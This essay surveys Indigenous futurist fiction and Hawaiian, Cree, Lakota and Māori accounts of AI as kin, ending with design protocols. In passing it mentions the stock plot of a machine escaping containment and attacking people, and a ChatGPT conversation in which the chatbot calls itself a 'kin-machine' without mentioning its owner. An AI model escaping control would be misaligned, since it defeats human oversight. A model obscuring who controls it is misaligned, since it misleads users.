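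Rice's *Moon of the Crusted Snow* (2018) opens on a much smaller scale, when an Anishinaabe reserve in northern Ontario loses its phones, internet and power at the start of winter. Nobody knows why, and food stops arriving from the south. Evan Whitesky, a young father who hunts and works for the band, helps the community ration its supplies and rely on the rules for sharing game. Then Justin Scott, a white stranger, arrives with a snowmobile and a collection of guns and asks to stay.

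Rice makes a well-armed loner, Scott, the main danger. Readers of stories about the collapse of civilization have come to expect such a man to know what to do, and neighbours to turn on one another once the shops are empty. The council lets Scott in, as hospitality requires, and he gathers followers and undermines the sharing on which everyone depends. This makes the book a first-contact story on the scale of one village. In the end the survivors leave the reserve, where the authorities had put their ancestors, and build a new settlement in the bush.

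Burns argues that for writers like Rice, the end of colonial capitalism doesn't prevent Indigenous futures and is even an opportunity to revive Indigenous cultures. Her reading fits the book's last pages better than the winter before them. Rice's characters had relied on the grid and the grocery store like most Canadians, and they have to keep their dead in a garage because the ground is frozen. Knowledge of hunting and sharing improves the community's chances, but the book doesn't support Burns's stronger claim that these writers present Indigenous futures as certain.

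### Doubts about "post-apocalyptic"

In Rice's novel, an elder named Aileen tells Evan that "apocalypse" is a silly word and that she has never heard an Ojibwe equivalent. She says her people's world has ended several times. Her point shows a weakness in calling such fiction post-apocalyptic, since the prefix implies one catastrophe that is now over. Burns finds that both novelists portray colonialism as ongoing, which fits Whyte's account of the present better than Gross's.

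Another worry is that the label ties Indigenous writers to disaster. In his foreword, Taylor objects that Native novels and plays too often keep to the past, social dysfunction and what he calls the "hangover problems" of colonization. He considers these worthwhile subjects but asks why there can't be more, and he points to Native murder mysteries, erotica and adventure novels with elves. He is discussing Native literature in general, and two of his own nine stories involve alien visitors and the memory of conquest. Still, a publisher who wants every Native author to write about the end of the world is also imposing a narrow expectation.

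In *Indigenous Sciences, Technologies, and Science Fiction with Grace Dillon*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Dillon says that the Anishinaabe novelist Louise Erdrich needed ten years to get her science-fiction novel *Future Home of the Living God* (2017) published because the industry wanted "the great Native American novel" from her.

*The Buffalo Hunter Hunter* (2025), by the Blackfeet writer Stephen Graham Jones, is one of the most prominent recent books in the field, but it fits the label "futurism" badly because it is a vampire novel about the past. In 1912 a Blackfeet man named Good Stab tells a Lutheran pastor in Montana about his long life since a vampire bit him, the slaughter of the buffalo, and the massacre of 1870, in which US soldiers killed about two hundred Blackfeet people. Jones changes one rule of the genre by having his vampire gradually turn into whatever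 he feeds on. If Good Stab drinks only the blood of white hunters he becomes white, and to remain Blackfeet he has to prey on his own people. His dilemma presents forced assimilation as horror, at a time when the Blackfeet world is being destroyed.

### Machines with a place in the world

Writers who put Indigenous characters near advanced machines also have to deal with the older image of the "vanishing Indian", a figure who belongs to the past and can't survive contact with the modern world. Burns finds a version of it in James Cameron's film *Avatar* (2009). Its blue-skinned Na'vi, whom Cameron modelled on stereotypes of Indigenous people, have feathers, bows and a spiritual bond with nature, while the humans have all the technology. The film portrays the Na'vi sympathetically, but their world stays safe only if they avoid machines.

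Damon Badger Heit, a Cree writer, reverses the relationship in "The Inheritors", a story that Dillon describes on the podcast. An AI leaves an overheated Earth with most of its people and returns billions of years later to find it frozen. The people living underground speak Cree, so the AI must learn their language, and it soon studies how they pass knowledge between generations. It knows that its ship has left and will return under another AI, which may be dangerous. Dillon says the people will prepare for the second AI by telling stories about it.

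Taylor wrote the bleakest of these stories, "I Am... Am I". Researchers at the company FutureVision are trying to build a program with the mind of an insect. A programmer finds the words "I am…" on a screen, and his colleague Gayle Chambers, an ethicist, begins typing replies. The company seals the new mind off from every network, and the head of research wants a guarantee that it is harmless. Chambers gives it encyclopedias and history, which she expects to be innocuous. The mind begins to worry about whether it has a soul. It reasons that Christians believe God gives people their souls, but that humans made it, so many believers might not welcome it.

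After reading about First Nations cultures, the machine announces that it is happy and no longer puzzled by its own nature. School Library Journal's *Take Us to Your Chief*, a short review, describes the machine as turning to Native spirituality as a way to relate. When the machine asks for more, Chambers hesitates, then loads the material and goes home. Overnight the machine learns what colonizers did to the peoples whose beliefs had comforted it. By morning it has erased itself, leaving the words "I was" on the screen.

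In the familiar version of this plot, the machine escapes and attacks people. Several of Taylor's characters mention having seen such films, and the company's safeguards are meant to prevent that outcome. The programmer warns that a mind with nothing to examine except itself may become unstable, but Chambers dismisses him. Taylor makes the machine's isolation worse by having it find a tradition in which it might belong but which it knows only from documents.

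In "Mr. Gizmo", Taylor gives a machine the opposite role. On the day of his grandmother's funeral, a Kwakwaka'wakw teenager whose father died in prison and whose mother is missing decides to kill himself. His old toy robot starts talking. It explains that objects have spirits, which have always watched over his people's history, and persuades him to live, partly by reminding him how much his ancestors survived. The toy has little or no computing hardware. It can speak because objects in Taylor's fictional world have spirits, so the story doesn't raise the question of whether a program has become conscious.

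Taylor, who is Ojibwe, invented the Kwakwaka'wakw stories in "Mr. Gizmo". In a note at the end of the book, he warns against citing the toy's speeches as Kwakwaka'wakw teaching and admits that making up another nation's stories would normally be very bad manners. The story therefore reflects one Ojibwe humorist's imagination and is no evidence of what the Kwakwaka'wakw believe about robots.

### Three stories from the position paper

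The position paper that Lewis edited contains fiction by people who also make digital art or software, and they describe machines in more technical detail. Scott Benesiinaabandan, an Anishinaabe artist, based "Gwiizens, the Old Lady and the Octopus Bag Device" on his memory of a small story he read in a rare book room in Winnipeg in 2001. He has never found the book again.

In his retelling, a sickness is killing a village. A Little Boy meets an Old Lady with sharp, shining teeth who carries an octopus bag. This is a decorated pouch with eight long tabs that Algonquian-speaking peoples have traditionally used for medicines and fire-making tools. Her bag holds a device that will cure everyone. To win it, he must pin her to the ground within three attempts. If he fails, she will eat him. A frog gives him medicine for the first bout and a wolf scouts ahead for the second, but he loses both.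 He goes to the third exhausted, throws down the knife, arrows and moccasins his family made or gave him, and collapses just as he reaches her. When he wakes, she has gone and the bag is around his shoulders.

Between the episodes, Benesiinaabandan explains that the wearer holds the device against the cheek. It stores memories and computes using the wearer's own DNA, so no two are alike and no company can supply one system for all. It would also need no mined materials. None of this is possible today, and he places it in the far future. As a comment on technology, the plot is more interesting than the device's design. The boy can't take the device by strength or trickery, and by the third bout he can barely recall his grandfather's face or his mother's smell. The story ends before anyone uses the device, so the reader never learns whether the cure works or those memories return.

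Lewis's own contribution, "Quartet", combines a poem with a sketch of a child growing up with three AIs. The poem mentions places on Oʻahu, though Lewis calls the child simply "the kid". Each AI has a different foundation:

- AKO-akamai reasons from Hawaiian ideas of love of the land, responsibility and family. It assumes that there is enough, and its first duty is to keep it that way for future generations.
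- Aanissin takes its name and outlook from an account of the Blackfoot language by Leroy Little Bear and Ryan Heavy Head. It perceives everything as constant change, and past, present and future as one whole.
- Heʻe, the Hawaiian word for octopus, has eight largely independent parts. It translates Aanissin's strange perceptions into something AKO-akamai can use.

AKO-akamai then makes suggestions to the child. All four develop together, so every such group would end up different. Lewis borrowed the idea of several minds sharing one set of senses from the novelist Peter Watts, and the idea of pairing differently built AIs from Alastair Reynolds, neither of whom is Indigenous. He added the idea of basing the differences between the minds on particular peoples' thought. Engineers usually give an agent one objective, but Lewis makes it easy to picture a system that has to reconcile several outlooks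 before it acts. He doesn't describe a serious disagreement, though, so it's unclear who would give way if the child wanted something that AKO-akamai thought would harm the land.

"Dreams of Kuanoʻo", by the Cheyenne software engineer Michael Running Wolf, has conflict from the first page. A visitor from Nevada lands in the restored Queendom of Hawaiʻi, where his headset charges him 0.001 of a cryptocurrency coin for every five seconds of English he speaks in public. An AI named Kuanoʻo checks his driving record and credit history, finds that his friendliness score is only 3.4, and doubles the fee. He could speak English freely in a Waikiki bar, but the wait is ten hours and entry costs 0.05 coin a day, about the price of two minutes of English at his new rate. After he insults Kuanoʻo, his score falls to 3.32. If it drops below 3.3, he faces deportation and a fine. He also has to sit through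 a lesson on Hawaiian history and take a test. During the lesson, Kuanoʻo interrupts the official narrator to say that the land was stolen.

The joke depends on a reversal. English speakers seldom notice the effort and lost opportunities that living in English demands of other people, and here one of them gets an itemized bill. Running Wolf follows the story with a practical essay on how communities can collect recordings and train their own language software, and ends it by declaring Kuanoʻo "within reach". He evidently sees her as a goal, yet her methods include automated background checks, a social credit score and penalties for rudeness, which many people would call oppressive if any other government used them. Indigenous ownership of the system doesn't settle who sets the threshold at 3.3 or how a visitor could appeal, and the complaints line charges by the minute and answers only in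 Hawaiian.

### What a story can establish

A single convincing story can show that an assumption is optional. "Quartet" makes it hard to argue that an AI must have one objective, chosen in advance by its designers, and *Moon of the Crusted Snow* makes it hard to argue that people without electricity must end up fighting over food. But a story alone can't show that the alternative would work, because the author decides how everything turns out. Lewis's three AIs, for example, cooperate because he wrote them that way. Someone would have to study communities that have been through a long power cut to find out whether rules about sharing help an isolated community survive one.

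Burns makes a different claim for fiction, that novels about Indigenous futures help to bring those futures about because people act according to what they can imagine. The working group in Hawaiʻi relied on a similar idea when it used future imaginaries, or shared visions of the future, to guide its workshops. Burns's claim is plausible, but Burns studies texts, and the evidence for it would have to come from readers and what they did after reading.

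Fiction is better suited than a design document to finding faults in a proposal before anyone builds it. A design document for Kuanoʻo could list language revival, respect for local norms and education for visitors, and few people in the working group would object. Running Wolf's story shows a tired man with unpaid parking tickets dealing with the system, and within a few pages the reader knows what questions to ask about it.

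## Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota accounts of AI as kin

*Making Kin with the Machines*, an essay about real machines by Lewis and colleagues, opens its conclusion with Taylor's toy robot telling the boy that it has always been conscious, as have his bed and his bike. Lewis and colleagues want readers to take a thought like this seriously outside fiction. They propose that people widen their "circle of relationships" to include the nonhuman things that now fill the world of computing, from network daemons (small programs that run unattended in the background) to robot dogs and AI that might one day match human intelligence. Ito's manifesto had called for "extended intelligence", which they found too centred on human beings.

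The essay takes its account of respect for nonhuman beings from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who describes two attitudes. People discipline themselves to act responsibly towards other forms of life, and they try to establish communication and covenants with them on mutually agreed terms. Anyone can practise self-discipline towards a laptop, but a covenant needs a partner who can refuse the terms. The essay does not explain how a machine that a company has trained to comply could refuse.

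After this shared opening, Arista, Pechawis and Kite each write about one people's thought. They differ on who can be a relative, how one becomes a relative, and what relatives owe each other.

### Arista: AI as land that nourishes people

Arista begins with Hāloa, the elder brother whose body became taro. She cites a version that a Hawaiian-language newspaper printed in 1929, in which he is the stillborn child of Wākea, the expanse of the sky, and Wākea's daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani. Their second child is also named Hāloa, and the elder brother feeds him and all the generations after him. Hawaiians are therefore kin to taro by descent.

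AI has no such ancestry, so Arista uses a pun to include it as kin. *ʻĀina* is the Hawaiian word for land, and by writing it as "ʻĀIna" she suggests treating AI as people would treat "all that nourishes and supports us". Arista regards layered meaning, *kaona* in Hawaiian, as the normal way of thinking among the peoples of the Pacific, so a pun may be stronger support for a moral claim than it looks. But it isn't evidence that AI nourishes anyone. Taro has fed Hawaiians for centuries, and AI has not yet sustained people in a comparable way. Her proposal works better as a standard for builders, who should make something that sustains the people and land around it.

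The Hawaiian account judges AI by whether it is pono, a word that covers what is correct, balanced and beneficial. Arista holds that nobody can assess pono for one individual alone, because quality of life shows only in the health of land and people together. She recalls that King Kauikeaouli used the word in 1843, when he celebrated the restoration of Hawaiian rule by declaring that righteousness (pono) perpetuates the life of the land. An app that delighted all its users could still fail this standard, for example if its data centre drained a valley's streams.

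Arista also asks what happens to mana, a word for power, life force and prestige, when people and AI deal with each other. People currently imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases the mana and wealth of its developers. She objects that this one-sided arrangement upsets the balance among humans as well as between humans and AI, and threatens what the earth can sustain. An outsider could check part of this, without settling what a machine is, by finding out who gains money and influence from the system and who loses them.

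Arista is less specific about what people owe the AI itself. Her model is reciprocal teaching, *aʻo aku aʻo mai*, in which the teacher also learns. In 2015 she started a Facebook group, "365 Days of Aloha", to show that *aloha* means more than the tourist industry's "hello and goodbye". She had planned to explain the word in short written pieces, but found that people needed much more context. Imagining that she was training a virtual audience, she added recordings of songs, chants and hula, and asked for corrections when she got something wrong. She concludes that humans are not above learning from new things such as AI. This describes the attitude of a good teacher, but sets no limits on what an owner may do to a machine.

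### Pechawis: a place in the Cree family

Wahkohtowin is the Cree term for kinship and for being related to others, within and beyond the family. Pechawis explains it with the help of Keith Goulet, whom he describes as a knowledge and language keeper. Pechawis sets some of his section of the essay in a speculative future where conscious machines can mix with people through avatars.

The Plains Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate, and some things an English speaker would call lifeless are animate. A record player is animate, for example, while a record, a radio and a television set are inanimate. Certain toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Pechawis describes animate and inanimate as different states of being, neither better than the other.

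Cree grammar lets speakers easily call a machine animate, and whether a thing is animate may depend on what somebody is doing with it. But the grammar doesn't determine who is kin, because in Pechawis's account all things, animate or inanimate, have a place in wahkohtowin. Which place an AI would have remains an open question.

When Pechawis asked whether Cree people would accept AIs into the circle, Goulet replied with the kinship terms they would use. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and an older sister would be *nimis*. There would be words for AI uncles and aunts too. An AI would therefore join as a particular relative, older or younger than the speaker. Pechawis then asked whether Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle. After some thought Goulet answered, "yes, but with a proviso", and explained that he, like most people, would treat a baby giraffe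 differently from his baby grandchild. He seems to have meant that an AI could be a relative without having the claims of a grandchild.

Early in 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner party for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. He was surprised that most of the guests opposed it, and more surprised by how vehement some were. One wrote to him afterwards, "I am cautious about making AI kin", because people had already advanced AI as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Pechawis calls such fears well grounded, but concludes that Cree understanding "tells us these machines are our kin" and that people should imagine the relationship from love rather than fear.

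One dinner party is limited evidence of what people thought more widely, and Pechawis doesn't say how many guests there were. But the guests were responding to the proposal itself, which few people had heard of in 2018, and he had no reason to exaggerate opposition to his own view.

Pechawis would introduce an AI relative to Cree culture. He expects that an advanced AI could learn Indigenous languages easily. Once it was fluent, Cree hosts, which Taylor's doomed machine never had, could share their way of understanding with it and might even invite it to sacred ceremonies. This is partly his answer to the fear that powerful AIs will carry their makers' values. He also asks whether an AI would gain a spirit on becoming self-aware or might already have one, and whether AIs would have their own spirit world.

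### Kite: stones, spirits and the making of relatives

Kite asks how people could form relationships with AI if their worldview doesn't include nonhuman beings. She writes that Lakota thought already includes them. She borrows the term "interiority" from the anthropologist Philippe Descola, who uses it for what people usually call mind, soul or consciousness. In the Lakota world, animals, ghosts, rocks, trees and the weather have interiority, as do medicine bundles, regalia and weapons.

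Wakȟáŋ is the Lakota term for what is sacred and cannot be understood. Kite quotes George Sword, an Oglala holy man, who called it the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and nonhumans. Breath and spirit come from a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, whom Kite distinguishes from the Christian God. People can see the spirits in other beings, draw them out and even bribe them, but they can't create them. This rules out two common science fiction plots, in which a machine comes to life by itself or an inventor brings it to life. Kite leaves open whether machines already contain spirits that came from elsewhere.

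Her account depends most on a Lakota understanding of stones. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), speaks of the stones in his hand as ancestors who know what is happening in the world and want to help. In the Lakota sweat lodge, according to Rural Intelligence's *Lakota-Led AI Research Explores Ethics Through Indigenous Knowledge*, people call the heated stones Grandfathers and Grandmothers and do not mean it as a metaphor. In a talk quoted in ArtReview's *Kite When Dreams Become Datasets*, Kite asked what computers are if not stones or rare minerals that people have mined, melted and soldered. A relationship with AI is therefore also a relationship with the mine, and with the people and animals who already had relations with that place.

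Those relations can involve bloodshed. In *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, a 2019 conversation with Kite and Lewis, Garcia gives the example of coltan, a metal ore used in electronics. Anyone who regards coltan purely as a resource can put the people killed in wars around its mines under the label "conflict minerals" and stop thinking about them. Kite told Garcia that the only thing that interested her in Western work on AI and machine learning was that "we had to write a new language in order to communicate with rocks".

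The Lakota also have a formal ceremony for making relatives, the huŋká, which binds two people to each other and to everyone else who has been through it. Kite quotes the ethnographer James Walker, who recorded that anyone who wants to become huŋká should consider carefully whether they can provide for the feasts. They should give away all their possessions for the occasion and ask their relatives and friends to give as well. The person who seeks the relationship therefore takes on a duty of generosity. Kite says that the ceremony makes human relatives, but she draws from it a principle of reciprocity, which she herself extends to all beings.

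Kite extends Deloria's thought in a similar way. He wrote that "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine" and called the result slavery. His complaint relies on a difference between living things and machines, so it leaves open how one should treat a machine. Kite argues that nobody is safe from slavery under a worldview that "can enslave even a single object". All four authors back this with history, noting that scientists and preachers once declared their peoples nonhuman. They argue that treating the human-like as slaves corrupts every relationship it touches, including the master's own.

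The history is sound, but it only partly supports Kite's general claim. Enslavers did deny that their victims were fully human, but it doesn't follow that treating a hammer as only a tool leads anyone towards slavery, and most people do so without harm. The argument is stronger for machines that talk and plead like people, since a habit of ordering them about might carry over to humans. Psychologists could test that, but the essay offers no such test.

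### Where the three accounts disagree

Pechawis writes mainly about conscious machines, though he also wonders about the spirits of other machines. Arista asks how power moves between people and AI and what happens to the land, and never makes an inner life a condition of kinship. Kite suggests interiority as one possible answer to who can be a relative, but also says she isn't arguing about which entities qualify or are intelligent enough, since Lakota thought makes the question irrelevant. These statements are consistent if interiority is so common that nobody needs to test for it. In that case, a machine's cleverness doesn't strengthen its claim to be a relative, and a chatbot has no better claim than the phone it runs on or the rock the phone came from.

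They also mean different things by AI. Pechawis thinks of individuals, each shaped by its purpose, its programming languages and its developers' values, so that a military AI and one that runs a power grid would be profoundly different beings. Kite thinks of materials and where they came from. If a company deleted a model but kept its servers running, a Cree family in Pechawis's future might have lost a younger sibling, while every stone in Kite's account would still be there. If the company instead moved the model to new servers and scrapped the old ones, the loss would be the stones rather than the sibling. In both cases, Arista would ask whether the change left the land and people better off.

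The three accounts also differ in how they would admit a relative. In the Hawaiian story, kinship comes from descent, and people maintain it through daily practices such as farming and sharing food. Goulet's kinship terms would let a Cree family admit an AI by working out what to call it. The Lakota ceremony requires expensive gifts, and even the most generous person could not give a machine a spirit. All three authors reject the idea of AI as a mere tool or slave, but they do not share a procedure for making it anything else. In their joint conclusion, they say they don't know whether frameworks like theirs can scale into general guidelines.

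### Kinship compared with consciousness

Many philosophers hold that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it is conscious, and in particular if it can feel pleasure or pain. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that this idea widened moral concern from humans to animals. The paper takes a relational position on AI, but draws it from posthumanist scholarship and not from any Indigenous people's thought. It compares seven frameworks for governing AI and finds that all of them treat every encounter between a person and an AI as the use of a tool. The paper proposes assessing how a system affects relationships before people rely on it, with a companion chatbot as the worked example. It does not claim that any current system is conscious.

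Grounding moral status in consciousness has the advantage of protecting strangers. A rat in pain is in pain whether or not anyone counts it as a relative. If duties came only from relationships people chose to form, no one would owe anything to a suffering AI that no community had adopted. Kite and Pechawis avoid this result because for them everything is already in relation. Arista's version is more vulnerable to it because her tests concern the balance between those in a relationship.

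The disadvantage is that the view yields no duties to a machine until someone finds out whether it is conscious. The 2018 essay describes consciousness as something "which even we do not understand". The essay's account still supports saying today that a mine was wrong to poison a river. A philosopher who cares only about conscious beings can agree, because people and animals drink from the river, but would disagree with Kite about whether anyone had wronged the stone.

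### Objections to treating AI as kin

The dinner guest who called AI an exploitative, capitalist technology had a practical worry. Most AI systems are company products, and a customer who thinks of one as a relative may forget who owns it. In *Entangled (“whole shebang”) Relationality in AI Kin-Machine Engagement*, Andreotti published a conversation with ChatGPT that shows how this could happen. The chatbot, under the name Aiden, introduces itself as a "kin-machine" and a participant in the web of life, without mentioning OpenAI, the company that built it and can change or withdraw it at any time.

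In the conversation with Garcia, Lewis made the same charge against people who see AI as a tool. He said that they "don't have to think about it as a product of human effort", and that this lets both developers and users hand off responsibility to the machine. He also asked what sort of engineering produces things that people's lives depend on but that the engineers don't really understand.

Lewis is right that people blame the machine, but the word "tool" probably doesn't enable this. Drivers call a car a tool, and courts still hold manufacturers liable for faulty brakes. Opaque systems make it hard to say who caused a harm, whatever people call them. Kite has the better reply, because her kinship includes the whole chain from the mine onwards, so anyone who accepts it must also ask about the company. Arista's question about who gains mana has the same effect. *Relation-Oriented AI*, a chapter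 by Brown, Whaanga and Lewis, likewise objects to treating AI systems, their materials and their energy sources as discrete units. *AI and relationships*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, lists relationships with developers among its questions, next to the relationship with the AI. The objection therefore succeeds against making kin with just the chatbot, which is how most customers would encounter the idea.

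Kinship has never meant treating everyone alike. This is the reply to the worry that if the phone, the chatbot, the mine and the river are all relatives, calling something a relative may give no reason to favour it. Goulet distinguished a younger sibling from an older sister and a giraffe from a grandchild, and Hawaiians have a rule about arguing when poi is on the table. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis and colleagues say that AI has to fit into a web of relations grounded in territory, community and history, so the details would differ from place to place.

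This shows that kinship can guide choices, though the 2018 essay rarely discusses specific ones. It offers no rule on whether a family may switch off an AI relative, copy it, sell it or replace it with a newer model. Relatives' needs may also conflict. A larger AI requires more minerals, so being generous to the machine means taking more from the stones. The three accounts are more helpful for deciding whether and how to build an AI than for deciding how to treat an existing one. Kite has since developed the part about building into a series of steps.

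The traditions may not extend kinship to factory-made goods. Kimmerer, the Potawatomi botanist, says in an interview described by The Earth & I that Anishinaabe and many other Indigenous languages address all living beings as family. Her example is the sugar maple, and she suggests the English pronouns "ki" and "kin" for the natural world. She isn't discussing AI, but a server is not a living being in her sense. Pechawis noticed that people's willingness to accept AI seemed to depend on how human or natural they thought it was.

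Kite and Pechawis can answer that their traditions include objects that people make. The list of beings with interiority includes Lakota weapons and regalia, and the Cree record player came from a factory. Citizen, Herangi and Tawhiao (2024) give a more detailed Māori case in *Weaving Potentialities and AI*, where they discuss whether AI can have *mauri*, or life force. Toni Herangi, who is from Tainui, compares AI to a *mere*, a short weapon usually carved from stone. The stone already has mauri. The carver brings out a new form, and when people give the weapon an ancestor's name, that person's mauri and mana also enter it. She observes that AI also comes from natural materials, although "it hasn't given birth to us, we've given birth to it".

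Hollie Tawhiao, of Ngaati Tiipa, agrees that AI has mauri and thinks it might count as a person. But its *whakapapa*, its layers of descent and relation, differs from that of a river such as the Whanganui, which people along its banks regard as part of themselves. She calls the comparison "a bit 'apples and oranges'". She wants Māori to consider first what AI's potential is for them, and says they need better access to knowledge about it to do so. Two Māori speakers can't settle the matter for Hawaiian, Cree or Lakota people, but their example shows that a tradition can give a manufactured thing a place without giving every manufactured thing the same one. The mere gained its standing through carving, ritual and an ancestor's name, and a rented chatbot has no comparable history.

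### Indigenous scholars on kinship since 2024

Kite still defends the idea, but with a stronger warning about who may use it. In her 2026 essay *Handdreamers' Role in the Reforming of the Pupil*, she repeats that stones can have interiority and that computers are "just melted stones". She adds that people can't take Indigenous ideas without the responsibilities that come with them. Relationships with nonhuman beings rest on covenants that particular communities have kept for millennia, she writes, and no outside system can represent or defend them. On this view, a technology company could not adopt kinship as a design theme. Kite also complains of a double standard, according to a Rural Intelligence report from a March 2026 open house at her research centre at Bard College. She says critics first ask why Native people use new technology at all, then expect them to meet a higher ethical standard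 than anyone else who uses it.

Arista and Lewis have put more weight on what AI could do for communities. In *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*, written after the first Hawaiʻi workshop, Arista says that her interest in AI continues the central concern of her work, carrying ancestral knowledge into digital form. In 2022 she told the radio programme Marketplace, in *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI*, "We're interested in keeping the sovereignty of our knowledges intact". Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez likewise seek AI systems that communities can shape to nurture themselves and the beings around them. They quote the 2018 essay on dialogue with nonhuman kin, but their main argument does not depend on calling an agent a relative. They reject definitions of intelligence as the property of a single agent, because an agent always enters a web of relations that existed before it.

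The clearest refusal comes from Australia. For *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) showed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people a picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to someone reconnecting with their culture. Participants asked whom such an Elder would speak for and answer to. Carlson and Worrell conclude that AI can't carry obligations, be accountable or be connected to Country, the Aboriginal English word for land and everything that belongs to it. They think better AI would not change this.

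*Relational Futures*, by Carlson and Worrell, reports on an online survey with 36 respondents and yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants. These samples are too small to show how common a view is among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and the report presents its findings as initial. According to Bledsoe's (2026) summary in *Been briefed*, many participants used AI, though with mixed confidence, and they saw benefits for language revival and access to services. But they objected to a "false relationality" that takes the place of reciprocal relationships between people. The report's recommendations include clear limits on AI in care and relational contexts.

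Carlson and Worrell also begin with kinship and responsibility, but they reject AI as a relation because, they argue, a machine can't meet the obligations of one. A defender of the 2018 essay could point out that taro and stones don't answer to a community meeting either, though taro feeds people and, for Standing Cloud, stones help them, so both already give something in return.

The two sides also consider different positions in a family. Elders have authority because of what they have carried for others over many years, and participants refused to give that authority to a program. Goulet's first example was a younger sibling, and he compared AI to a baby. A baby owes its family nothing yet, but the family expects that to change as the child grows up. Pechawis hopes that a self-aware machine with Cree hosts could grow into such a relationship, while Carlson and Worrell think that no machine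 could.

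## Protocols for building technology

Engineers can act on kinship duties without settling whether a machine can be a relative. Most of the duties in the Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota accounts concern relatives that a community already has, such as its elders, its land and the stones under it. Engineers can help or harm these relatives whether or not the machine is one too. A protocol turns these duties into instructions that people can follow.

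The position paper that Lewis edited draws on the ceremonial, computing and laboratory senses of "protocol". The first Hawaiʻi workshop followed ceremonial protocol by opening with ʻawa (kava), to remind participants of their obligations to the place and to their own communities.

A ceremonial protocol for sharing stories may start with the question of whether the teller has the right to pass them on. Computing protocols can leave this question out. For example, the standard for sending email covers addresses and delivery but has no step for checking whether the sender had any right to share the contents.

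Researchers in Aotearoa have combined laboratory and ceremonial protocols by basing rules for handling human brain tissue on tikanga, Māori customary knowledge and practice. Lewis and his co-authors regard this work as a model. It suggests that custom can govern precise technical work without making it impossible.

### The seven guidelines

The working group wrote its "Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design v.1" for anyone who wants to develop AI with Indigenous communities. The guidelines mostly state aims and leave the procedure open. A company that plans to sell software for transcribing recordings of elders, for example, would have to rely partly on interpretation to decide what to do differently.

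1. Locality: the company would start with one community and design for its needs. It would not build a general product for "Indigenous languages" and adapt it afterwards.
2. Relationality and reciprocity: the software would keep track of how people and other beings depend on one another. A recording about a fishing place would stay linked to the speaker's family, the river and the fish, where an ordinary archive might file it by date. Each community would decide whether the AI itself has a place among these relations.
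3. Responsibility, relevance and accountability: the company would answer to the community before its investors. In practice that probably requires a contract under which the community can halt the project.
4. Governance from Indigenous protocols: if the community tells certain stories only in winter, the archive would close them in summer.
5. The cultural nature of computation: the developers would look for their own customs in the design, such as the assumption that every recording has a single owner who can license it.
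6. Ethics for the extended stack: a stack is the set of hardware and software layers that a system runs on, and the working group extends it to the mine and the rubbish dump. An ethics review that would normally begin with the training data would begin with the ore. The core rule is to do no harm.
7. Data sovereignty: the company would need the community's permission for each new use of the recordings. As Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* points out, permission to put an oral history in an archive doesn't automatically cover training an AI system on it.

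The working group doesn't rank the seven guidelines, so a developer has no guidance when two of them conflict. The third puts the partner community first, while the sixth also protects people outside it who live beside a mine or a data centre. If the elders' community urgently wants its transcripts and the job needs new servers, a developer could cite the third guideline to justify building and the sixth to justify refusing.

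Indigenous people who work in the industry face the same conflict. In *Data is the new bison*, Appel describes a panel near Calgary at which Jason Carter, an AI entrepreneur from Onion Lake Cree Nation, acknowledged how much water and energy data centres use. He still saw the telecommunications company Telus's planned data centres in Vancouver as a chance to shape algorithms with Indigenous knowledge.

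### Kite's sweat lodge and computer

"How to Build Anything Ethically", Kite's chapter of the position paper, covers procedure in more detail. She asks how people could build a computer in a Good Way, the Lakota expression for following ethical protocols, with seven generations of descendants in mind. Her model is the sweat lodge, whose builders already treat its stones as relatives. She wrote the comparison with her relatives Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis and presents it as her family's teaching, not as the view of all Lakota.

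The work starts long before construction. Someone who hopes to run a sweat lodge first serves as Fire Keeper at another person's lodge and learns slowly from elders. A computer builder would likewise study with a committee of people who know about computing, ethics and mining. Next, the builder has to establish a need. For a lodge, this might be a family's lack of a place to pray or practise medicine. The builder then identifies everyone the work affects. For a computer, that includes the communities and land that supply the raw materials, the materials themselves, the people who transport and assemble them, and the users.

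Taking materials requires an exchange. Whoever cuts the sixteen willows for a lodge offers tobacco, or a piece of hair if there is no tobacco. Kite asks what miners offer the earth in return for metal. She suggests fair wages as a start for the people involved, and restoring the land for its other inhabitants. She wants computers to eventually need no newly mined material.

Lodge builders pray each time they cross and tie two willow poles, and the poles form an eight-pointed star at the top. Kite thinks circuit designers could also combine function with symbolism. She compares preparing the processor and memory to the Fire Keeper's work, starting a program to waking the stones, and software to the songs. Electric current becomes information much as water on the hot stones becomes steam. The builder then names the finished computer and announces it to everyone it affects, as Lakota people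 hold a feast for a new object that has a spirit. A lodge's materials return to the earth at the end of its life, and a computer's makers would likewise remain responsible for repairing, reusing and disposing of it.

The comparison is most useful in its first and last steps, which give builders duties that few of them now accept. The middle steps mostly draw parallels, and knowing that a program resembles a song doesn't help a programmer decide what to write. The step about need could stop a project, but Kite doesn't apply it strictly enough to her own example. She says the computer is meant to house an AI in an object made in a Good Way, which assumes that somebody needs the AI.

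A complete AI would require eight such procedures, including ones for data collection, software architecture and oversight. Its builders would ask the same questions in each. Kite admits that some of her proposals aren't possible yet and that others would require a radical change in how technology companies operate.

### Her questions applied to a graphics processor

Most large AI models run on graphics processors, which are chips that perform many calculations at once, or on similar chips. A buyer who asked Kite's questions about a graphics processor today would get partial answers.

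| Question | What the buyer could learn | What the buyer probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should the makers consult? | Which experts know about chips and mining | Who has authority to speak for every place that supplied material |
| Whom does the chip affect? | Who lives near the main factories and the data centre | Who lives near most of the mines |
| What is it made of? | Its elements, such as silicon, copper, tin and gold | Which mine each metal came from |
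| What do people and land get in return? | Some companies' published policies on wages | How much reached a particular miner or repaired a particular valley |
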